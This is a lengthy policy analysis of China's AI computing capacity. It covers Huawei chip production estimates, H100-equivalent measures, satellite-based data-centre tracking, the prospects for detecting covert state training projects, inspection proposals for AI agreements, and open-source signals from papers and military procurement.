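The supply of dies depends on how many silicon wafers a factory processes, how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of the dies work (the yield). SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's dies. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and expected Huawei to need at most 20,000 of them.

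Each of the two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, and about 80 fit on a standard wafer. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would make 1.6 million dies. Even if only 30% worked, Huawei would have enough for 240,000 processors a month, or nearly 3 million a year. No published estimate of Huawei's output for 2025 comes close, so something else must be limiting production.

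Most analysts think memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks by then, according to Epoch AI. That is enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started to produce HBM, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable. South Korean firms began shipping HBM3 in 2022.

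Published estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, collected several of them in December 2025:

- The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips.
- People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000.
- SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the shortage of memory.

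McGuire also worked through a case of 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate, to show that Huawei could not catch Nvidia even on extreme assumptions. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for 2025. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had earlier reported a Huawei target of 400,000 for that year.

Some of this disagreement comes from what analysts count. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100 and the older 910B about 0.34, so a total that doesn't separate them could be off by half. Components that Huawei bought abroad also add to the disagreement. TSMC unknowingly made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei could have used them in chips it finished in 2025, and an analyst who looked only at SMIC would have missed them. Engineers who took a 910C apart found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean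 companies.

For 2026, Epoch gets 1.5 million chips by adding up the memory available for each type:

- 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory
- 430,000 of the 910C, using the last of the stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT, using Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT, using smuggled HBM

Epoch inferred that the 950PR uses slower memory partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory modules are too far from the dies to be HBM. It notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. But half of Epoch's total is the 750,000 figure, which comes from another press report about Huawei's plans, so the match is only partly independent confirmation.

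The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. The B300, the top chip of the Blackwell generation, equals about 2.4 H100s, so this is roughly 150,000 to 380,000 H100e, compared with Epoch's estimate of 880,000. By either estimate, Huawei will make only a few per cent of what Nvidia makes. But the two estimates lead to very different answers about how quickly China could replace American chips.

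### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures only peak speed, which is a reasonable guide to training because training depends mainly on arithmetic. But when a model answers a user, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so its speed usually depends on how fast the data arrives.

Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e when converted by arithmetic speed. Counting each as one H100 would raise China's legal imports from 463,000 to about 1.7 million H100e, and its total compute from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The 4.1 million figure would be a better guide to how many people Chinese companies can serve, and the 2.8 million figure to how large a model they can train.

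The choice of measure also affects how far behind Huawei looks. Its Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but roughly the same memory speed. Epoch compares the chips Huawei could make in 2028 using only Chinese HBM with Nvidia's output that year. Huawei's total is about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and 3.2% by memory speed.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip works in practice. A 910C has about 77% of an H100's peak speed, but DeepSeek's researchers measured its performance at about 60% of an H100's, according to McGuire. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

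Supply-side totals include some chips that nobody can use. Zakaria does not subtract burned-out chips, and Nvidia will not repair smuggled ones.

### Later totals

By late 2026 the estimates were much higher. IFP puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post. IFP expects rentals abroad to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million over the same period, and American-designed chips to make up about 65% of the 2027 total. The rental forecast now depends heavily on how BIS applies its November rule.

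In November, ChinaTalk published a new model that lowered its estimate of the rented share from over a third to about a fifth. Chinese companies seem to be renting slightly more than before, but the share fell because the estimate of their other compute grew much faster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips in large clusters at about 1.2 million H100e, against 1.03 million for all rentals in April. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million H100e, more than twice the April estimate and well above IFP's.

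The new model also gives reason to doubt the old one. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch's data that data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. If the total is now 1.2 million, China would have started the year with about 0.5 million, which is half the April estimate and below the bottom of its range. The April estimate may have been closer than this suggests, because some of the new capacity may have opened before April and the 1.2 million excludes smaller clusters.

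China's National Data Administration publishes its own total, which was 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The agency does not give the precision of the numbers used in those calculations. An H100 does about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so China would have the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in the first case and 0.8 million in the second.

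Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China, excluding rentals, is 1.8 million, which fits the 16-bit reading well but not the 8-bit one. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that the official total had reached 2,450 exaflops, or 2.45 million petaflops, by July 2026. IFP's total for 2026 is about 2.7 million H100e, excluding rentals and smuggled chips, which again roughly matches the 16-bit reading. The official count may be one of the better checks on outside estimates if analysts can establish which precision it uses and whether it includes smuggled chips.

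### How far ahead America is

Ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 6 to nearly 200, mostly because they measure different things.

By ChinaTalk's April figures, the rest of the world has about 17 million H100 equivalents (H100e), six times China's total. The American lead would be smaller, since other countries own some of those chips. Epoch compares only what Nvidia and Huawei will make in 2026: 23 million H100e against 880,000, or about 26 to 1. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the ratio would be nearly 200 to 1.

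IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates a US lead over China of 21 to 49 times in AI compute produced in 2026, assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling. Blackwell chips, unlike the older H100 and H200, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate than using 8-bit numbers. The lead is 49 times if American developers make full use of 4-bit calculation and 21 times if they stay with 8-bit.

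The figure cited most often for the US lead over China is 16. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, while ServerNews gives IFP's 16 as the lead in compute for training. Only the training ratio fits IFP's other numbers. If the ratio covered all computing, China's 4.6 million H100e would imply about 74 million for the United States. Nvidia's entire 2026 output plus the 20 million that existed earlier comes to 43 million, and chips from Google, Amazon and others would probably not make up the difference. Applying the ratio to all computing would greatly underestimate how much China has for serving users.

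### What one developer can use

One organisation trains a model, usually on one large cluster, but a national compute total doesn't show who owns the chips or where they are. Of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents in Corvino's estimate, only about 128,000 are used for training, and some 20 organisations share them.

The chips are also very unevenly spread among companies. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have much smaller reserves. The smaller companies have made several of China's best models, so the developers a foreign government most wants to follow could be severely short of chips even if the national total is large.

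ChinaTalk's November model tries to estimate how much compute China can use for frontier training by counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. This raises the share that is rented from a fifth to a third. Carnegie says Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia, although Zakaria thought in April that overseas data centres were probably too far from China for large-scale training.

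American companies use much more compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic alone was using about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly as much as all the large clusters that Chinese companies now rent combined.

A government could pool chips held by separate companies into a single project. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's AI compute, but describes a scenario in which China, with 15% of the total, gathers 10% into one national project. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%, at most twice as much as that project, although the United States would still have several times as much compute as China overall. An estimate of China's total chips would not reveal the pooling, because the total would stay the same.

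## Finding data centres and detecting secret projects

A government that pooled its country's AI chips for one project would have to house them in data centres. The chips in a large AI data centre use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, so the site needs a large power supply and rows of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Analysts can use satellite photographs of that equipment, along with local paperwork, to estimate how much power a site uses and roughly how many chips it holds.

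### From cleared land to a chip count

Epoch AI, which keeps a public record of AI data centres, learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases, according to its *Methodology*. If its researchers know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and compare the buildings there with others by the same company. They found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, this way.

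Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row beside it
- a substation, which connects the site to the grid (in the United States this is usually an open yard, while in China a building often covers it and only the cables show)

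Satellite images are better for following construction than for finding sites from scratch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had also worked on the Epoch records. Analysts can date the clearing of the land, the foundations, the steel frame and the roof, and images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of servers will fit. Analysts can also use images to check company announcements. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati data-centre builder, said the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

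Permits can provide information that images cannot. In the United States a company normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup generators, and the application often gives their number and power, along with the address and owner. Local governments differ in how much of this they publish. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site is running, but a state can keep foreign drones out of its airspace.

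The researchers then calculate the number of chips in four steps:

1. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the heat that each unit can remove.
2. They divide the total by an allowance for heat from sources such as lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, the power available to the servers and network equipment.
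3. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For chips other than Nvidia's, they take the chip's rated power and multiply it by 1.74.
4. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of the type that the owner was probably installing at the time, and convert the result to H100e.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Together, the towers could remove an estimated 210.5 megawatts of heat. The cooling water flow given in a permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100 equivalents of computing capacity.

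The best-documented Chinese example is a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows it building by building:

| Date | What the images showed | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing, after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked in front | 87 MW | 41,000 |
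| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Analysts can tell that a fan is turning because a satellite's camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so moving blades leave a coloured fringe. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but no water vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the building, so the researchers did not count it. They expect Building 2 to open in late December because a local government announced in September that the building had passed a completion check, and fitting the servers takes about another three months.

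The researchers believe the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910C and 910B chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, 81,000 H100e would be about 105,000 of the 910C, or more if many are the older 910B. The 81,000 estimate assumes that only about 76% of the racks hold servers, the rate reported for the surrounding district. If all the racks held servers, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means roughly 120 to 240 megawatts. The researchers adjusted their cooling model to fit the same sites they used to check it, so its errors at new sites may be larger. They once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts as a result. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens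 of thousands of chips.

A wrong guess about the type of chip could cause a larger error. The largest site in Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 megawatts, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100e. Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. With chips as efficient as those in Memphis, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times the published figure. Satellite images cannot show whether some racks contain smuggled Nvidia chips.

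### How much of China the records cover

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its records covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. They cover much less of China's. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in the database in September were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that the chips inside China amounted to 1.8 million H100 equivalents. Horinger's 81,000 would be less than 5% of that total.

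The records also leave out most sites that opened before 2024, so they would miss an older data centre refitted with AI chips. China has many state-built data centres from earlier years.

Journalists still learn of some sites before analysts find them in satellite images. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the matter cited by TechNode (2026). The chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has now, and DeepSeek intends to use them to serve users. A photograph of the finished site alone would not show an analyst who owned it or what it was for.

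Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts than a research organisation, so Epoch's coverage is a minimum for what Washington can see.

### Could a state train a frontier model unseen?

Whether a secret data centre can be found depends first on how large it has to be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size below which data centres become too ordinary to notice. It relies on a test by Joshua Clymer, who trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed the four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

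| Chips (H100e) | Power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is unusual for a building that small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Ten thousand H100 chips could do the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1 in about 12 days. This assumes that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, the estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A model that took 10²⁷ calculations, 250 times as many, would occupy the same chips for about eight years. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could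 train it in about ten months.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips. That run would draw about two gigawatts even with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. A state could plausibly hide the training of a model like R1, but not a project of that size on a new site.

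Long construction times also help monitors find data centres. Horinger's first building began operating 20 months after land clearing started, and a state trying to hide such a site would have to conceal it throughout construction.

The supply chain is a weaker check on secret projects than it first appears. Koopmanschap and Barten use data covering 20.2 million H100e, of which 15.7 million can be traced to a particular company. They think much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for and set a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the data assigns 1.12 million of the untraced chips only to China as a whole, which doesn't help to identify the building they are in. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 also differ by at least 500,000 H100e, five times the size of a 100,000-chip project.

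National electricity use is also a poor clue. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the American grid and 2.5% of China's. A 100-megawatt project would add less than 0.01% to China's load. A utility would notice such a customer, but Chinese utilities answer to the Chinese state. Even with their records, an analyst could confuse a data centre with a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that runs day and night.

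Secrecy is harder to keep among people. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the United States kept Los Alamos, the wartime town where scientists designed the atomic bomb, off every map. Soviet intelligence still had sources there. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

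A state could also divide the work among several sites. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported early that year that researchers at Google DeepMind had reduced the data that distant sites must exchange during training by a factor of about 100. This undermines policies that assume a powerful model needs one vast data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about groups of about 5,000 chips, which are too small for satellites to detect reliably. Twenty such groups would make a cluster of 100,000 chips.

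*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) finds it more likely that other countries would notice a secret training network. It simulates training across many small sites and concludes that such a network would need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one. Some of those technicians would probably talk. But this assumes an agreement that already requires states to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Without that requirement, a state could use twenty medium-sized data centres and employ far fewer people.

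The easiest way to hide a project is to run it in a data centre that is already known. A site can switch from serving customers to training a model without any change visible from space. The 81,000 H100e at Horinger could do 10²⁷ calculations in about a year if they worked together at 40% of peak speed. Epoch's researchers often do not know who uses a site even in the United States, where companies keep many rental deals secret. Satellites therefore give good warning of a new giant site but little warning of a secret project in an existing one.

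Estimates of the chance of detection are rough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States and China together could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% of 20 million H100e would be 300,000, enough for three clusters of 100,000. The 98.5% figure assumes that both governments cooperate and have access to the manufacturers' customer records. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability. They think a state actively concealing a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e might succeed, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

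It is easier to suspect a secret AI project than to confirm or rule one out. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that a large military complex could house such a project. He says he found no public evidence of large-scale computing there, and adds that China would conceal any evidence if the project existed. Photographs of an empty-looking site therefore could not disprove a theory like this.

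### What secret collection could add

Satellites help a government estimate how much computing a rival could do, but it also wants to know how good the rival's unreleased models are. Intelligence agencies have three main ways to find out. None depends on trade as directly as sales records do, which is partly why opponents of chip sales rely on them.

A human source inside a laboratory might know whether a secret project exists, how its latest model performs and what its managers plan next, but may see only part of the work or exaggerate its importance. Intercepted communications are more likely to show which organisations are working together, who has moved where and what they are buying. Cyber espionage could give an agency internal test results, training records or the model's weights. With the weights, the agency could test the model itself, though it would learn only how good that version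 was.

AI laboratories are attractive targets for spies. Lawfare points out that more than 90% of public data centres rent space to several companies, so an American developer may share a building with other firms. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on interviews with over 100 specialists, including former state hackers, concluded that securing a national project to build superintelligence would not be easy. A Chinese project would face much the same problem.

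Secret intelligence collection can also produce false alarms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, and compares this with past searches for weapons of mass destruction. It cites the British inquiry of 2004 for the comparison. That inquiry followed the failure to find the weapons that intelligence reports had described in Iraq. Secret AI work would be even harder to judge, because a laboratory may own the same chips whether or not it has a secret model.

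### Inspection by agreement

Inspectors could examine how known chips are being used, which satellites miss. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, treats compute as one of the most promising things to check because developers cannot do without it.

In the checks Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample to confirm that the record is accurate. The site would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run. Another approach limits the connections between small groups of chips, so that they can still answer users' requests but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

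Most of the checks that are ready to use are intrusive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates periodic inspections, continuous on-site monitoring and the tracking of shipments through manufacturers as technically ready. It gives its lowest rating to location tracking and usage controls built into chips, which would let a government check that a rival is keeping the same promise while learning less about the rival's business.

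The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead, goes furthest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter of what R1 took, and require approval for smaller runs above a hundredth of that limit. Any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Either country could demand an inspection of a suspicious site, and intelligence agencies would help find undeclared chips.

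Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found that most concentrate on stopping cheating at known sites and give less attention to hidden ones, although inspectors can only monitor the chips they know about. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, governments would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. That search gets harder every year because developers learn to do more with fewer chips, so smaller sites come to matter.

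The paper proposing the draft agreement acknowledges that the agreement would impose losses on industry and financial markets, give up some benefits of more capable AI and surrender the American lead. It also says that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

Inspections could expose secrets too. To repeat a developer's training job, inspectors need its code and data, and a computer that neither side can use to steal them. Scher and Thiergart say such a shared system would be hard to set up. Secure chips could let inspectors confirm a job without seeing its contents, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a state.

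A rival could also exploit gaps in the wording. Within months of the draft's publication, MIRI, whose staff had written it, found that it would allow training spread across many unregistered sites. MIRI then added a limit on the total memory of each cluster. In its simulation, this limit would force a cheat to use five times as many sites and pay nearly twice as much.

A much smaller agreement might work with existing tools. If each government declared its data centres above 10 megawatts, the other could compare the list with its own satellite images without sending anyone across the border. A site missing from the list would be evidence of cheating, but neither side would learn what the other was training at its declared sites.

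## Reading publications, official records and hiring

Satellite images and inspections can show where a rival country's chips are, but analysts mostly rely on what people there publish to learn what its researchers are working on, what its army wants to buy and whom its laboratories employ. Chinese developers describe their models in technical reports, military units advertise for suppliers, and researchers sign their papers. This material costs little to collect, and much of it is frank because its authors are writing for colleagues, customers or officials at home, though they leave out whatever those readers do not need or should not see.

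### Counting papers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does much of the counting of AI papers. Its Emerging Technology Observatory produces the *ETO Research Almanac*, which merges several databases of scholarly work and uses statistical models to identify articles about AI. An article counts once for each country in which one of its authors works, so a paper by two people in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to both the American and Japanese totals. A Chinese citizen at a Texas university counts as American. Users can limit the results to the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, which removes much of the minor work.

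Publication totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI publication. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which summarises a Stanford University report, gives China 17.8% of the world's AI publications. An unsigned briefing, *China expands global role in artificial intelligence development*, puts China's share at nearly 36% in 2025. The two probably count different kinds of paper, so an analyst who switched from the first to the second would roughly double China's apparent share.

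Acceptance at a selective conference is a better sign of quality. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counts papers from Chinese institutions accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024. Tsinghua University had 643, Peking University 458, Huawei 228 and Tencent's AI laboratory 197. A research academy of China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, had nine. That count is a poor measure of how much AI work the missile maker does, since it has few reasons to publish.

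The Emerging Technology Observatory says it cannot measure military and commercial research or know how much of it exists. It warns users against relying on publications alone to judge which country is ahead.

The counts are also out of date by the time they are published. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a 2026 update that extended the data to 2024, and the Georgetown figures in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) stop in the same year. Both therefore end just before DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington, in January 2025.

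Trends over several years can still give useful warning. In a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019, 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's 2025 Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* By 2022 the shares were 42% and 28%. These figures gave observers reason to expect strong Chinese models before they arrived, but could not show which company would build them or when.

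An American researcher may know what a Chinese co-author plans to try next, which no database records. Researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Governments rarely ask co-authors about such plans, and asking too often would discourage the collaboration.

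Some researchers now analyse what papers say instead of counting them. Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026), in *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, used language models to find out which large AI models scientists had used or adapted in papers from 2012 to 2024. China and the United States dominated. This method is one of the few ways to measure how widely a country uses AI, although it covers only scientists who publish.

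### Technical reports and code

Developers often publish a technical report alongside a model, and it contains more information than any count. It typically describes the model's design and training, and sometimes the chips. ChinaTalk based its estimate of Chinese training on the 2.788 million chip-hours given in DeepSeek's report on V3. Reports also give test scores, which outsiders can check by running the model.

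Documents from 2026 trace how far DeepSeek has moved from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, which matters for judging American export controls. Epoch AI had reported that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei hardware. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had done some of the training, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model as China pushes for tech autonomy* (2026). DeepSeek acknowledged using Nvidia chips but did not say whether export bans covered them.

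Two papers from outside the company appeared in July. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, for the whole V4 family on a large Huawei system. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that vLLM, a popular program for running models, works on Huawei chips only through a separate plugin, which partly matches the Nvidia version and changes from release to release. In September DeepSeek published programming tools for Huawei's chips and described a system that links 128 of the chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

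On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve customers on Huawei chips, together with figures from live traffic. According to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*, the figures compare Huawei's Ascend 950DT with a competing chip that DeepSeek did not name, both running the V4.1 Flash model at peak demand that afternoon.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
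| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one request | about 138 tokens a second | about 239 tokens a second |
| Income per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | about 118 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

By the last measure, a Huawei chip did about 37% as much paid work as the competitor. Industry analysts generally think the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, both Blackwell chips. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* provides another clue, that the published code supports Nvidia processors labelled SM100, Nvidia's designation for those Blackwell chips.

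If the industry is right about the competitor, DeepSeek has been serving customers on chips that Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle, which fits what Will DePue inferred from its models. While advertising its success with Huawei, DeepSeek may have revealed more about its Nvidia supply than it intended.

The figures also help estimate compute. By peak arithmetic speed, a 950DT is worth about half an H100 and a Blackwell chip about 2.4, so the Huawei chip should do roughly a fifth of the Blackwell chip's work. It did more than a third, which is much closer to the ratio of the two chips' memory speeds. H100e therefore seems to understate how much work Huawei's newest chips can do when serving users. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, which would match about 33,000 Blackwell chips by arithmetic speed but about 59,000 by the December figures.

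That calculation relies on data from one model on one afternoon. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, and the system could reuse earlier work for 97.2% of the input, which inflates income per chip and may favour one design over the other. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek gave no chip prices, electricity use or maintenance costs, so nobody can tell which system is cheaper to run. DeepSeek also has reasons to praise Huawei, because the two are partners and Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips. But anyone with the right hardware can run the code, so a large exaggeration would be risky.

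None of this shows that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model from the beginning, and DeepSeek published nothing comparable about training.

### When the papers stop

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped to discover the spontaneous fission of uranium two years earlier, looked for new work on fission and found that papers on it had stopped appearing in American journals. He concluded, correctly, that there was a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

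Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, gives Flerov a smaller part than the story suggests. A Soviet agent had already sent Moscow the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. It arrived in October 1941, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, and nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Reports of German work on a bomb arrived by another route, and Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942. It is unclear whether he ever saw Flerov's letter, according to the museum's *Georgy Flerov*.

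Flerov could infer from the silence that a project existed, but not how far it had got or how the bomb would work. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the Soviet project, learned from the stolen report that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. Soviet scientists had also learned a good deal from published papers. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that a bomb would take about ten kilograms. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish.

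Silence is harder to interpret in AI because companies have ordinary commercial reasons not to publish. Flerov saw researchers who had published freely until a war began stop publishing on a whole subject. By the Hoover Institution's count, DeepSeek published five papers on its main models between January 2024 and January 2025, and the next did not appear until December 2025. The gap of nearly a year could have been a sign of secret work, but the failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips explains it equally well.

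Narrower omissions are easier to interpret. A developer that names its chips in one report and leaves them out of the next has probably changed something it does not want to discuss. A well-known specialist who stops publishing may have joined a classified programme or a company, become a manager, or retired. An analyst would need other evidence, such as a new employer or a military funder, to tell which.

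### What the army says it wants to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy much of their equipment through public notices that invite bids or announce the winner. Analysts collect the notices, search them for terms such as "large model" or the names of chips, and group them by buyer, supplier and purpose.

CSET has done the most systematic work. Its February 2026 report, *China's Military AI Wish List*, covers thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). Perry World House calls the collection unusually direct evidence of what Chinese investment in military AI looks like in practice. The requests show the PLA trying to bring AI into command and control, communications and cyber operations, among other fields.

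These notices show what units want, but a unit may ask for a system that no supplier can build, or cancel the purchase. Award notices are firmer evidence because they name a supplier. An earlier CSET study collected more than 2,800 AI-related awards from the same two years. But an award does not prove that the system worked or that soldiers used it.

In a separate study from June 2025, *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future used procurement notices, patents and research papers to examine generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. It concluded that the PLA had very probably adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work. A patent shows that someone designed such a system, and a paper shows that someone tried one, so agreement among the three sources is stronger evidence than many examples from any one of them. All three are better evidence of intentions and prototypes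 than of results.

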